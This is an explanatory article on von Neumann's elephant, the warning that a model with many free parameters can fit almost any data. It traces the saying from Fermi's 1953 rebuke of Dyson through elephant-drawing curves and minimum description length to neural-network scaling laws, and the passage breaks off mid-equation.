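# Von Neumann's elephant: the warning against fitting models with free parameters

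## Fermi's objection to Dyson in 1953, and where the remark comes from

Von Neumann's elephant is the saying that a scientist with four adjustable numbers can fit an elephant, and with a fifth can make it wiggle its trunk, to give its best-known form. Scientists use it as a warning about models with free parameters, which are numbers that the theory does not fix and the modeller must set by fitting data or by judgement. Many models contain them, and with enough of them a model can match almost any set of measurements, so the match is poor evidence that the model is true. The saying is named after the mathematician John von Neumann, but it owes most of its fame to the physicist Freeman Dyson, who told the story of a short and painful meeting with Enrico Fermi in 1953.

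### The meeting in Chicago

Dyson (2004) recalled the 1953 meeting with Fermi fifty years later in the *Nature* essay *A meeting with Enrico Fermi*. In 1953 Dyson was a young professor at Cornell University with a large group of students and postdocs. He had earlier helped to calculate atomic processes using quantum electrodynamics, the theory of electrons and light, and the results had matched experiment very closely. The Cornell group hoped to do the same for the strong force, which holds atomic nuclei together. In Chicago, Fermi was measuring how mesons, short-lived particles that feel this force, scatter off protons. The group calculated the same scattering from pseudoscalar meson theory, which treats protons, neutrons and mesons as elementary particles ("pseudoscalar" describes how the meson's field behaves under mirror reflection). The work took about a year and a half, as Dyson recalled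 in Web of Stories' *Work on the strong interactions*, and by the spring of 1953 the calculations agreed "pretty well" with the measurements. Dyson took graphs of the results to Chicago by Greyhound bus.

Fermi hardly glanced at Dyson's results. He asked after Dyson's wife and baby son, then said there are two ways of doing calculations in theoretical physics. One, which he preferred, is to have a clear physical picture of the process, and the other is to have a precise and self-consistent mathematical formalism. He told Dyson, "You have neither." Dyson asked why the meson theory was not a self-consistent formalism. Fermi replied that quantum electrodynamics works because its forces are weak, and because a physical picture guides the physicist wherever the formalism is ambiguous. The meson theory had no such picture, and its forces were so strong that nothing converged. He said the group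 had reached its numbers only through "arbitrary cut-off procedures" that rested on neither solid physics nor solid mathematics.

Dyson brought up the agreement with the data only at this point, "in desperation". Fermi asked how many arbitrary parameters the calculation used. Dyson thought of the cut-offs and said four. Fermi replied that his friend von Neumann used to say "with four parameters I can fit an elephant", and that with a fifth he could make its trunk wiggle. That ended the conversation. The group finished the paper so that the students would have a publication, then split up to work on other things.

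The elephant is so memorable that it tends to crowd out the rest of what Fermi said. Spelled out, his argument seems to be this:

1. A calculation in theoretical physics earns trust from a clear physical picture or from a self-consistent formalism.
2. The Cornell calculation had no clear physical picture.
3. It had no self-consistent formalism either, since nothing converged without arbitrary cut-offs.
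4. So only the numerical agreement was left to support it.
5. Four arbitrary parameters could have produced that agreement even if the theory were false.
6. Therefore the agreement did not support the theory.

Fermi raised the parameter count at step 5, in reply to an attempt to rescue the theory. Having four parameters was not his reason for rejecting it. He called quantum electrodynamics a good theory, and it has free parameters too, among them the charge and mass of the electron. But the same measured charge and mass are used for every process quantum electrodynamics covers, whereas nothing outside the calculation constrained the Cornell cut-offs. At step 5 Fermi quoted a joke instead of demonstrating his point. He did not try other values of the cut-offs to see what else they could fit.

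### Cut-offs and quarks

The cut-offs that troubled Fermi were a response to the difficulty of calculating with the strong force. In quantum field theory, physicists predict the outcome of a collision by adding up contributions from all the ways it could happen. The more complicated contributions carry higher powers of the coupling constant, which measures the strength of the force. For electromagnetism this constant is about 1/137, so its square is below 1/18,000 and the later terms soon become negligible. For the strong force, *Strong but free* (Freiberger and Thomas, 2014) reports that experiments suggested values from 7 to 57. Even at 7, the successive powers are 7, 49 and 343, and the sum never settles. Dyson's group therefore used the Tamm–Dancoff method, which keeps only the simplest combinations of particles.

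Many of the individual terms pose a further difficulty because they are themselves sums over every momentum that an intermediate particle could carry, and some of these sums are infinite. To get a finite answer, the physicist imposes a cut-off by hand, counting the contributions up to some momentum and ignoring those above it. The series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... is similar. It grows without end, but stopping after ten terms gives 2.93, and stopping after a thousand gives 7.49. If nothing in the theory determines the cut-off, the physicist can choose one that gives the number measured in the laboratory, which makes the cut-off a free parameter.

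Physicists did work this way. McLean (1955), in *Two Non-Perturbation Treatments of Double Meson-Nucleon Scattering*, a Glasgow doctoral thesis, describes how two other physicists, Sartori and Wataghin, tackled the same scattering with a different approximation. They needed a cut-off momentum to get finite results. By choosing the cut-off and the coupling constant suitably, they obtained very good agreement with the most important of the measured quantities and rough agreement with the others.

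McLean judged that the results from Dyson's group at Cornell had no quantitative agreement with experiment, although their general pattern was much closer to the data than that of the crudest approximation. Dyson, however, remembered a good match. The published calculation may have differed from the graphs that Fermi saw, or later accounts may have overstated the match. If McLean was judging the calculation that Fermi saw, then four parameters were not enough to fit one set of scattering data closely, and step 5 was weaker than it sounded.

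McLean also drew from the partial success of the two calculations the kind of encouragement that Fermi had refused to give Dyson. That success seemed to show that the pseudoscalar interaction was "not inconsistent with experiment" and that both approximations had some validity. This conclusion was cautious, and McLean then applied the theory to a different process, collisions that produce an extra meson, which was more useful than improving the fit.

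The theory was nonetheless fundamentally wrong. About a decade after the meeting, Murray Gell-Mann proposed that protons and mesons consist of smaller particles called quarks. A meson is a quark bound to an antiquark, and a proton contains three quarks. A theory that treats protons and mesons as elementary leaves out the particles between which the strong force acts, and no choice of cut-off can make up for that. Over the limited range of energies that Fermi had measured, however, a calculation without quarks could still look roughly right. Dyson credited Fermi's intuition, "and not any discrepancy between theory and experiment", with saving the group.

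The elephant remark alone shows only that the match with experiment did not settle whether the theory was right, because a theory with four adjustable parameters may fit whether it is true or false. Fermi's stronger belief, that the theory could not be right, came from its failure to meet his two requirements.

### A line and a quartic

An invented example shows how a close fit can go wrong. In it, the true relationship is the line y = x, and five measurements, written as pairs (x, y), scatter around that line because of measurement error: (0, 0.2), (1, 0.9), (2, 2.2), (3, 2.8) and (4, 4.1).

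The modeller first chooses a functional form, which is the type of equation, and then sets its parameters. A straight line, y = a + bx, has two parameters. By the usual criterion, the smallest sum of squared misses, the best line for the five points is y = 0.10 + 0.97x. It misses every point, but never by more than 0.21. A quartic, an equation with powers of x up to the fourth, has five parameters, so it can pass through all five points exactly.

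At x = 6, where the true value is 6, the line predicts 5.92 and the quartic predicts 27.9. Predicting outside the range of the data used for fitting is called extrapolation. The quartic extrapolates badly because its extra parameters fit the measurement errors, and its high powers of x magnify those errors as x grows. This is overfitting, which means matching chance features of the data so closely that the model predicts new data worse.

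In practice, modellers don't have the truth to compare with, but they can keep some of the data out of the fitting and use these held-out data only to test predictions. If one of the five points is held out, a cubic, which has four parameters, will pass exactly through the other four. The table gives the result for two choices of the held-out point.

| Held-out point | Measured y | Line fitted to the other four | Cubic through the other four |
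|---|---|---|---|
| x = 2, inside the range | 2.2 | 2.00 | 1.75 |
| x = 4, beyond the range | 4.1 | 3.80 | 1.40 |

The curve with the perfect fit does worse than the line both times, but it is off by only 0.45 inside the range and by 2.70 one step outside it. So a test on held-out data from the middle of the range can make an overfitted model look tolerable when it is useless for extrapolation. The line does well at x = 6 because the true relationship was assumed to stay straight. If the five points had been the start of a curve that bends upward later, the line would also have gone badly wrong, even with only two parameters, and no one could have predicted this from the five points.

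The post *strong theories, weak theories, not-even-wrong theories*, sent to a physics mailing list in August 1999, gives the limiting case, a theory that a person's weight is proportional to height, with a constant of proportionality that changes from person to person. The theory fits everyone perfectly but predicts nothing, because one has to weigh the person first to find the constant. Fermi in effect suspected that the Cornell calculation was too close to this case. Dyson's accounts mention no measurements held out from the fitting that might have shown otherwise.

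### Who said it first

The evidence that von Neumann made the remark is thin. It consists of Dyson's report of Fermi's recollection, published in 2004, almost fifty years after Fermi's death and more than forty-five after von Neumann's.

Dyson had told the story before, in Web of Stories' *Fermi's rejection of our work*, an interview from June 1998 that went online in January 2008. The interview follows the same order as the essay, with the two requirements first and the parameters last, and the sentence about the elephant is identical. But in the interview Fermi demands a "rigorous mathematical basis" where the essay has a self-consistent formalism, and he asks about "free parameters" as well as parameters "for the fitting". After the elephant, he adds that he does not find the numerical agreement very impressive either. The interview omits the exchange about quantum electrodynamics and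 the cut-offs.

The interviewer was Sam Schweber, a historian of physics who had himself worked on the Cornell calculation. He could have objected if Dyson had misdescribed the project, but there is no sign that he was in Fermi's office. A third version, which Freiberger and Thomas based on an interview of February 2013, has the elephant "wriggle" its trunk and gives the proton's mass and the strength of the force as examples of the uncertain parameters, where Dyson's essay mentions the cut-offs. The essay is the better guide because Dyson wrote it himself. All three versions come from Dyson, so they show that his story was stable but don't independently confirm it.

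Others heard the saying attributed to someone else, or to no one. Levenspiel, in *Catalytic Kinetics and Elephant Curves*, reports that chemical engineers credited it to Carl Friedrich Gauss, who died in 1855. They quoted it against colleagues who fitted reaction data with equations of three to eight adjustable parameters and then claimed to have found the reaction's mechanism. Their version was "Give me four parameters, and I will draw an elephant for you"; with a fifth, the elephant raises and lowers its trunk and tail. Levenspiel gives no German original and allows that there may be reasons to doubt the attribution. Gauss's name may have become attached to the saying because he was a pioneer of least squares, the standard method of fitting parameters.

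Brown (2011), in *Fitting an Elephant*, gives an anonymous version and calls it an old joke: "Five constants?? You can fit an elephant with five constants!" The 1999 mailing-list post has another version, in which a few extra parameters wiggle the tail. Its writer first heard it from a teaching assistant in a chemistry laboratory course, apparently about twenty years earlier.

The best evidence of the saying's age is a 1975 article by the chemical engineer James Wei, who tried to draw the elephant. Levenspiel and Brown both describe Wei as testing an existing saying, and the article's title, *Least Square Fitting of an Elephant*, would be strange if readers had not known the joke. The saying was therefore very probably in circulation almost thirty years before Dyson's 2004 essay, but it is unclear whether it was already attributed to von Neumann. Today in Science History's *Wiggle Quotes*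 gives Dyson's essay as its source, and no earlier printed version naming von Neumann has turned up, though one may well exist in an older book or journal.

None of this counts against Dyson's story. By Dyson's account, Fermi said only that von Neumann "used to say" it, and von Neumann could have been repeating a joke he had heard.

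## Drawing the elephant with thirty, eight, four and one parameters, 1975 to 2024

James Wei needed about thirty terms to draw the elephant in 1975. Others have since claimed to do it with four parameters, and even with one. They reduced the number mainly by changing what they counted as a parameter, so their drawings are a good test of how well the parameter count measures a model's flexibility.

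### Wei's thirty terms

Wei's target was an idealised drawing made up of 36 points. Burnham and Anderson (2002), in a textbook on choosing between statistical models, give the equations. Wei let t run around the outline and used least squares to fit two sums of sine waves, one for the horizontal position x and one for the vertical position y:

x(t) = α₀ + α₁ sin(πt/36) + α₂ sin(2πt/36) + α₃ sin(3πt/36) + ...

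y(t) = β₀ + β₁ sin(πt/36) + β₂ sin(2πt/36) + β₃ sin(3πt/36) + ...

The slow waves at the start of each sum give the broad shape, and the faster ones add detail. Wei tried 5, 10, 20 and 30 terms. He wrote that the 30-term version "may not satisfy the third-grade art teacher" but would get most chemical engineers as far as a preliminary design.

The number of parameters needed depends on how good the elephant has to be. Levenspiel thought Wei's elephants "not very elephanty" even with 30 terms, while Brown gets fairly close with 15. Burnham and Anderson point out that 36 parameters would have given a perfect fit, but this is true only if x and y each get 36, because the 36 points have 72 coordinates. Wei's x and y have separate coefficients, so the 30-term elephant seems to use about 60 numbers to describe 72, which saves little. Four parameters are far too few with this functional form.

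Other functional forms do better. Levenspiel published a four-parameter elephant in 2000, and R. Krishna of the University of Amsterdam made it raise and lower its trunk and tail. The best-known version appeared in 2010.

### Four complex numbers

Mayer, Khairy and Howard (2010), in *Drawing an elephant with four complex parameters*, used cosine waves as well as sines. A sum of sine and cosine waves of increasing frequency is a Fourier series. The cosines help because it takes an endless series of Wei's sines to reproduce even one of them exactly. The method has four steps:

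1. Move along the outline of an elephant and record the horizontal and vertical position at each time t. This turns one closed drawing into two ordinary curves, x(t) and y(t).
2. Write each curve as a Fourier series. The slowest waves give the ellipse that best fits the outline, and the faster ones add elliptical corrections, which Mayer and colleagues compare to Ptolemy's epicycles.
3. Drop every wave whose amplitude is less than 10% of the largest. This smooths the outline.
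4. Pack the coefficients that remain into complex numbers. A complex number such as 50 − 30i has a real part, 50, and an imaginary part, −30, so it holds two ordinary numbers.

The four complex numbers are 50 − 30i, 18 + 8i, 12 − 10i and −14 − 60i. Piotr Zolnierczuk turned the method into a short program, which John D. Cook published on a blog in 2011. Written out, its equations are:

x(t) = 50 sin t + 18 sin 2t + 12 cos 3t − 14 cos 5t

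y(t) = −60 cos t − 30 sin t + 8 sin 2t − 10 sin 3t

The curve traces the elephant once as t goes from 0 to 2π. At t = π/2, for example, sin t is 1, sin 3t is −1 and all the other waves are zero, so x = 50 and y = −30 + 10 = −20. The program plots y horizontally and −x vertically, which turns the elephant the right way up.

| t | x | y | Plotted point (y, −x) | Part of the elephant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
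| 0 | −2 | −60 | (−60, 2) | rump |
| π/2 | 50 | −20 | (−20, −50) | front leg |
| π | 2 | 60 | (60, −2) | underside of the trunk |
| 3π/2 | −50 | 20 | (20, 50) | forehead |

A fifth complex number, 40 + 20i, determines the eye's position and the trunk's wiggle. The program uses the imaginary part for both of the eye's coordinates, which puts the eye at (20, 20), directly below the forehead point in the table. The real part sets how far the trunk moves.

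### Choices that the count leaves out

One of Cook's readers joked that von Neumann would not be that impressed, since four complex parameters are eight real ones. Each complex parameter combines two unrelated real numbers. In −14 − 60i, for instance, −14 is the coefficient of the fast wave cos 5t in x, and −60 is that of the slow wave cos t in y. All eight numbers are even, which is unlikely for amplitudes measured from a drawing, so Mayer and colleagues presumably rounded or adjusted them by hand.

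Eight is still too low because it leaves out the coefficients that are zero. Jin and Yuan (2024), in *Fitting an Elephant with Four non-Zero Parameters*, count 20 when these are included. The highest frequency in the equations is five, and each of the five frequencies can have a sine and a cosine in each of two coordinates, which makes 20 possible waves. Mayer and colleagues kept eight of them and set the other twelve to zero after seeing which ones this elephant needed, so the zeros were also fitted to the data.

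The trunk involves more choices of this kind. Team Ocean's course notes, *NFYK22003U Computational Atmosphere and Ocean Dynamics*, include code based on a 2011 program by David Bailey that makes the trunk wiggle. Bailey noted that Mayer and colleagues had not specified how the fifth parameter controls the trunk, "so a guess was made". The code has to set where along the outline the trunk begins and ends, and what shape it takes as it bends, but these choices are not counted among the five parameters.

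Jin and Yuan tried to close such loopholes by stating the problem more strictly. The curve must use widely recognised functions, such as a Fourier series. It must have exactly four parameters or, as a weaker alternative, exactly four that are not zero. And it must show the key features of an elephant. Their own solution is an elephant seen from the front. They drew its face in a single stroke, took 100 points from the drawing and described each by its distance r from a centre and its angle θ. Because the face is symmetrical, all the sine terms vanish. The fitted equation is:

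r = r̄₀ + 47.84 cos θ − 51.12 cos 3θ − 20.43 cos 7θ + 31.58 cos 8θ

Jin and Yuan's four-parameter elephant also involves hidden choices. They calculated the constant r̄₀, the average distance of the 100 points from the centre, from the drawing, so it is a fifth fitted number. They print it only as a symbol, so nobody can redraw the face from the four coefficients alone. They also kept only the frequencies 1, 3, 7 and 8, and concede that the count is eight if the zeros are included. Their elephant therefore meets only the weaker condition, as they acknowledge.

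Jin and Yuan chose the front view partly because its symmetry reduces the number of parameters. This seems more defensible than their choice of frequencies, because anyone can know that an elephant's face is roughly symmetrical before looking at the drawing, whereas they could only have learned from the drawing to keep frequency 7 and drop frequency 6. A choice the modeller makes to suit the data is a hidden parameter, even if it never appears as a number in the equation.

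### One parameter with thousands of digits

Another of Cook's readers suggested getting down to four real parameters by using the digits before and after the decimal point separately, so that 50.30 would stand for 50 and 30. One can also reduce the elephant to one parameter by writing all eight coefficients in a row as 0.5030180812101460, with a few more digits for the signs.

In 2018 Steven Piantadosi, then at the University of Rochester, published a more elegant version of this trick under the title *One parameter is always enough*. A single smooth equation, with one adjustable number, can match any scatter plot as closely as one likes. Piantadosi's demonstration, as Mother Jones' *how to draw an elephant using trigonometry* (2018) describes, was a scatter plot of an elephant. Boué (2019), in *Real numbers, data science and chaos*, explains the construction step by step and extends it to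 sounds and pictures. With the data scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the equation is:

f(x) = sin²(2^(xτ) · arcsin √α)

Here x is the number of the data point (counting from 0), τ is a whole number that sets the accuracy, and α is the one parameter.

In decimals, for example, the values 0.37, 0.82 and 0.15 can be stored in a single number, 0.378215, by writing their digits in a row. The first two digits give 0.37. Multiplying by 100 and discarding the whole number leaves 0.8215, which begins with the next value, and repeating the step leaves 0.15. The equation does the same with binary digits, or bits, each of which is 0 or 1. Doubling a binary number moves its digits one place to the left, so τ doublings bring the next block of τ bits to the front.

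The logistic map, a rule famous from chaos theory, carries out this procedure with a smooth function. It replaces a number z between 0 and 1 with 4z(1 − z). If z = sin² a, then 4z(1 − z) = 4 sin² a cos² a = sin² 2a, so each application of the rule doubles the angle a. Adding a full turn to an angle does not change its sine, which has the same effect as discarding the whole number in front. Applying the rule xτ times therefore moves the block of bits for point x to the front, and the equation does all those steps at once. Because the sine distorts the values, the modeller stores an angle for each data point instead of its value.

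The parameter α has to be long because it encodes all the data. In Boué's example, 1,000 points with 8 bits each need 8,000 bits, or about 2,400 decimal digits. With 10 bits each, which distinguishes 1,024 levels, they need 10,000 bits, or about 3,010 digits. If α is cut short, the points stored in the missing digits are lost. Boué also made the equation reproduce a recording of a voice saying "Hello world" and small colour pictures of 3,072 numbers each, again by encoding the data in α.

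Boué also tested whether such a fit predicts anything. An α of about 230 decimal digits reproduced 95 daily values of the S&P 500, an index of American share prices. From day 96 the predictions depend on digits that encode no data, and they jump about at random within the range of the earlier prices. This is overfitting with a single parameter. The construction would give equally random predictions for any other data. The result does not show that one-parameter models in general predict badly, since others, such as a straight line through the origin, cannot fit arbitrary data.

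The economist Alex Tabarrok concluded in Marginal Revolution's *A One Parameter Equation That Can Exactly Fit Any Scatter Plot* (2018) that Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, is wrong, because a model with fewer parameters may be no better than one with more. This seems too strong, since the result only counts against measuring simplicity by the number of parameters. A parameter with 3,010 digits is not simple, and it would fail a version of Occam's razor that counted digits.

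### Counting bits instead of parameters

Counting digits, or bits, works because bits limit what a model can fit. If the functional form is fixed and the parameters together take B bits to write down, there are at most 2^B settings, and so at most 2^B different curves. A 10-bit parameter allows at most 1,024 curves, however ingenious the equation, while a 10,000-bit parameter can allow a different curve for every possible set of 1,000 ten-bit measurements. The number of parameters sets no such limit. Four parameters like those Dyson admitted to in 1953, each adjusted to three significant digits, hold about 40 bits in total. That could still be enough to fit a smooth set of measurements, in which each point nearly repeats its neighbours, but not a long set of arbitrary data.

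The hidden choices in the 2010 elephant can also be counted in bits. The eight coefficients are even numbers between −60 and 60, so each has 61 possible values and takes about 6 bits. There are 125,970 ways to choose 8 waves out of 20, and specifying the one Mayer and colleagues used takes another 17 bits. The selection of waves therefore adds almost as many bits as three more coefficients would, and the outline takes about 65 bits altogether.

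Minimum description length, a principle that Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, turns this kind of accounting into a method for choosing between models. Its simplest form is the two-part code, which *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) describes as a message from a sender, Alice. Alice transmits the parameters, and then whatever is still needed to reconstruct the data given those parameters. The best model is the one that makes the whole message shortest:

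total length = bits for the parameters + bits for the data, given the parameters

A model that fits badly has a long second part. A model that fits by storing the data has a long first part.

The five invented measurements from the comparison of a line and a quartic (0.2, 0.9, 2.2, 2.8 and 4.1) show how this works. Suppose sender and receiver have agreed to give every height to the nearest tenth, from 0.0 to 4.9. That makes 50 possible values, or 5.6 bits each. The quartic passes through all five points, so specifying it by its heights there means sending the data themselves, which takes 28 bits and saves nothing. To specify the line, the sender gives its heights at the two ends, 0.1 and 4.0, which takes 11 bits. The measurements then miss the line by at most two tenths either way, so each miss has five possible values, or 2.3 bits, and the five misses take another 12 bits. The message using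 the line is therefore 23 bits long, 5 fewer than with the quartic, even though the line misses every point.

The margin is small and depends on the sender and receiver agreeing beforehand how large the misses could be. It would grow with more data of the same kind, because each new point takes 2.3 bits with the line and 5.6 bits with a polynomial that gains a parameter for every point. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* notes that the precision of the parameters is also a choice. Extra digits lengthen the first part of the message and are worth sending only if they shorten the second part by more. The S&P 500 fit doesn't meet this condition, because its 760-bit parameter replaces exactly 95 prices of 8 bits each.

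Two parameter settings may also give predictions so similar that no realistic amount of data would be enough to distinguish them. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* therefore describes a refined measure of complexity, roughly the logarithm of the number of distinguishable distributions a model contains. A parameter that barely affects the predictions adds little to this measure, however many digits the modeller writes down.

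Counting bits also has a weakness, because the length of a description depends on the code. Jin and Yuan remark that without their rules one could define an "elephant" curve and draw it with zero parameters. Similarly, according to *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science*, a malicious or short-sighted modeller can always reduce the description of a particular data set to one bit by choosing a code in which that bit stands for the whole set. This moves the information into the code, whose length isn't counted, and the resulting model generalises terribly.

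Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, take this as a reason not to rely much on the simplicity of an individual model, since no code is privileged. They prefer to measure the capacity of a whole class of models, which is roughly its ability to fit any possible data. For models that sort points into two groups, the standard measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can sort in every possible way. The curves sin αx have only one parameter, but their VC dimension is infinite, so they show, as the one-parameter elephant does, that the number of parameters is not a reliable measure of capacity. Capacity also has a proven link to prediction. If it is low enough for the amount of data, error on the data used for fitting is probably close to error on new data from the same source.

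The practical remedy for anyone who still wants to use description length is to fix the code, including the functional form and the precision, before seeing the data. Piantadosi drew a similar lesson from the one-parameter equation, stressing constraints on theories "that are enforced independently from the measured data set". The description length of the 2010 elephant would then have to include the choice of waves, but the symmetry of an elephant's face would add nothing to it.

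## Neural networks and their scaling laws: when more parameters predict better, 2017 to 2026

In neural network research, "parameter" has two meanings. A network's parameters are its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, and a large language model has billions of them. A scaling law, an equation that predicts a network's error from its size, training data or computing power, has only a handful of fitted constants. Both weights and constants are free parameters in the sense of von Neumann's joke. Yet networks with more weights often predict new data better, and scaling laws with more constants sometimes do too.

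### Weights that can memorise anything

Michael Nielsen's online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* (2015) retells the story of Fermi and the elephant to introduce overfitting. Nielsen's small network for reading handwritten digits has 23,860 weights. After training on 1,000 images, it got all of them right but only about 82% of new ones. After training on 50,000 images, the same network scored 97.86% on those and 95.33% on new ones, so its accuracy on new images could not be predicted from the number of weights alone.

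Zhang and colleagues showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2017) that a network can predict well even when it has far more weights than training examples. They trained a network with about 1.6 million weights on 50,000 small photographs in ten categories. Without special precautions against overfitting, it correctly classified every training image and about 86% of new ones. They then gave the training images random labels and trained the network again. It still matched every label, which it could do only by memorising them, and did no better than chance on new images.

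Fermi's point therefore applies in full to the training data, because fitting the true labels proves nothing about a network that can fit any labels. It doesn't apply in the same way to the 86% result on new images, since memorising the training images doesn't help with those.

In one experiment in *Reconciling modern machine-learning practice and the classical bias–variance trade-off*, Belkin and colleagues (2019) fitted models of increasing size to 10,000 handwritten digits. The error on new digits fell at first, then rose to a peak where the model had just enough parameters to fit every training example. Beyond the peak the error fell again, a pattern called double descent, and the largest models made fewer errors than the best of the small ones.

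The five invented measurements used earlier show why the peak is where it is. With five parameters, only one quartic passes through all five points, and the measurement errors determine its shape, so it predicted 27.9 instead of 6 at x = 6. A sixth parameter allows infinitely many curves through the same points. One of them is the quartic minus 0.0304x(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)(x − 4), which changes nothing at the five points and predicts 6.0 at x = 6. Others predict worse than the quartic, so the extra parameter helps only if the fitting method selects a good curve.

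Andrew Gordon Wilson argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) that a preference for simple solutions explains why models with many parameters can predict well, and that this preference is not unique to neural networks. The modeller keeps a very flexible model but builds in a soft bias towards simplicity, for instance by penalising the higher powers in a polynomial. The quartic can be written as the best straight line plus three bending terms, which raise the prediction from the line's 5.92 to 27.9. A penalty that shrinks those terms to a hundredth of their size lowers the prediction to 6.14, although the equation still has five parameters. If the true relationship were curved, enough data would outweigh the penalty.

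This seems right but incomplete. It fits the lesson of description length that the number of parameters is the wrong measure of simplicity, but it doesn't explain which kind of simplicity a trained network tends toward, or why that kind should suit photographs or text. Sterkenburg and colleagues doubt that any code for measuring simplicity is privileged, and that doubt applies here too.

More weights do not always help. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, trained networks of ten sizes on handwritten digits and recorded each network's lowest error on held-out images during training. With all 60,000 training images, the best network had about 250,000 weights, and larger ones did worse. They saw no double descent, probably because recording the lowest error tends to hide the peak in error.

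### Five constants, fitted twice

The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who published it in 2022 and named their own language model Chinchilla. It has the form

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data. The other two terms are the loss added by having a finite network and finite data, and the exponents α and β set how fast these terms shrink as N and D grow. The five free parameters are E, A, B, α and β.

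Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) read 245 data points off a figure in the original paper, refitted the same equation, and got different constants.

| Fit | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022 | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2,085.43 | 0.3658 |

B is five times larger in the refit, but the larger β largely offsets this. For a network with 70 billion weights trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, as Chinchilla was, the original fit predicts a loss of 1.94 and the refit predicts 1.97. With a thousand times as many weights and tokens, they predict 1.72 and 1.83, so the gap roughly triples.

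The difference also affects how best to divide computing power between a larger network and more text. If computing power is proportional to N times D, the best N is proportional to computing power raised to β/(α + β). With 100 times the computing power, the best network is 8 times larger and trained on 12.5 times as much text under the original constants, compared with 10.6 and 9.4 times under the refit.

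In *(Mis)Fitting*, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) found that the fitted constants depend on where the search for them begins. When they started from the original constants, the search ended almost exactly where it had begun, but trying 4,500 starting points produced a closer fit with different constants. Five constants are few for 245 data points, so this is hardly the kind of overfitting von Neumann warned about. But the data determine the constants only loosely, and this affects extrapolation.

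Li and colleagues also surveyed 51 papers on scaling. Of these, 45 fitted a scaling law, but only 28 described how they fitted the curve and 19 supplied code for the analysis. Papers that reported the number of data points usually fitted each law to fewer than 50, and sometimes to as few as 4.

One of Li and colleagues' own experiments shows that the choice of data can change a scaling law's predictions, as adjusting a parameter can. The Chinchilla paper's rule of thumb is 20 tokens per weight. When Li and colleagues fitted only runs with at most 18 tokens per weight, the law recommended fewer than 18 for large training budgets, and when they fitted only runs with at least 22, it recommended more than 22. A count of the constants in the equation does not include this choice, just as it does not include the waves that Mayer and colleagues left out of their elephant.

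### A test with three to nine constants

Bryant and Liu compared several functional forms on nine sets of training runs, four of their own and five from published studies of language models. They held out roughly the 10% of runs in each set that used the most computing power, fitted every form to the rest, and measured how far its predictions missed the held-out results. They then repeated the test, holding out the runs with the most data instead, for a total of 18 comparisons.

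Their own form has eight free parameters:

L = E + (L₀ − E) · h/(1 + h), where h = a/N^α + b/T^β + cN^γ/D^δ

D now counts distinct training examples, and T counts all examples seen, including repeats. The three terms of h stand for a network that is too small, one that has trained too little, and one that is so large for its data that it overfits. L₀ is the loss of a model that guesses blindly. It follows from the task, so nobody has to fit it. For ten digits, it is the natural logarithm of 10, about 2.30.

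The table gives errors on the held-out high-compute runs for four of the data sets, and the median error over all nine. An error of 0.02 means predictions were off by about 2%. The Chinchilla and Farseer data come from training runs of language models. MNIST consists of handwritten digits, and TinyStories consists of simple children's stories.

| Functional form | Free parameters | Chinchilla runs | Farseer runs | MNIST | TinyStories | Median of nine |
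|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single input, bounded above and below | 3 | 0.067 | 0.104 | 0.295 | 0.331 | 0.121 |
| Chinchilla | 5 | 0.023 | 0.022 | 0.331 | 0.167 | 0.098 |
| Single input, one break | 6 | 0.068 | 0.103 | 0.308 | 0.335 | 0.128 |
| Chinchilla, adjusted for repeated data | 7 | 0.019 | 0.017 | 0.335 | 0.079 | 0.083 |
| Bryant and Liu's form | 8 | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.127 | 0.183 | 0.063 |
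| Farseer | 9 | 0.015 | 0.007 | 1.363 | 0.127 | 0.098 |
| Single input, two breaks | 9 | 0.067 | 0.104 | 0.308 | 0.336 | 0.127 |

The errors do not rise or fall steadily with the number of parameters. The three single-input forms, which have three, six and nine parameters, do about equally badly because none of them can separate the effect of a network's size from that of its data. The other nine-parameter form, Farseer, lets the constants for data vary with the size of the network. It does very well on the language-model runs it was designed for, but it is wrong by a factor of almost four on MNIST.

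The eight-parameter form had the lowest median error in 16 of the 18 comparisons. On the data sets where networks saw the same examples many times, this was mainly because the networks overfitted and the form has a term for overfitting. Without that term, the form has five free parameters, the same number as the Chinchilla form, and its error on MNIST rises from 0.127 to 0.867. The Chinchilla form cannot represent overfitting because its predicted loss always falls as N grows.

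On the Chinchilla runs, by contrast, the overfitting term improved predictions by giving the curve some general flexibility. Those networks saw each example once, so T equals D, and the data cannot distinguish the overfitting term from the one for too little training. The fitted term became a second curve for the effect of data, and it supplied 64% of h at the centre of the data. The constants were so loosely determined that β could have been anything from 0.11 to 5.11, so they give no basis for inferring a mechanism. The term still cut the held-out error from 0.021 to 0.008, presumably because more than 200 fairly smooth measurements left eight constants little room to fit noise.

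Bryant and Liu give these tests more weight than the fit to the training runs, noting that a form with three more free parameters "mechanically fits its training set better". Fermi's objection was the same, and testing on held-out runs is the right way to answer it. The result should still be discounted somewhat. Bryant and Liu proposed the winning form themselves. Three other forms beat it on the high-compute TinyStories runs, and it also lost on the MNIST runs with the most data. On the smallest data set the two tests gave the same errors for every form, so they presumably held out the same four runs, and the 18 comparisons amount to 17. The extrapolation was also modest. In a separate test, the form did as well as Farseer on seven large language-model runs that used 1.7 to 5.4 times the computing power of any run in the fit. A developer planning a much larger model would need the form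 to hold well beyond that range.

### Three more constants for every break

The forms with breaks come from Caballero, Gupta and colleagues, in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, a 2022 workshop paper. A simple power law is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. A broken power law joins several such lines with smooth bends:

y = a + bx^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d₁)^(1/f₁))^(−c₁f₁) · ...

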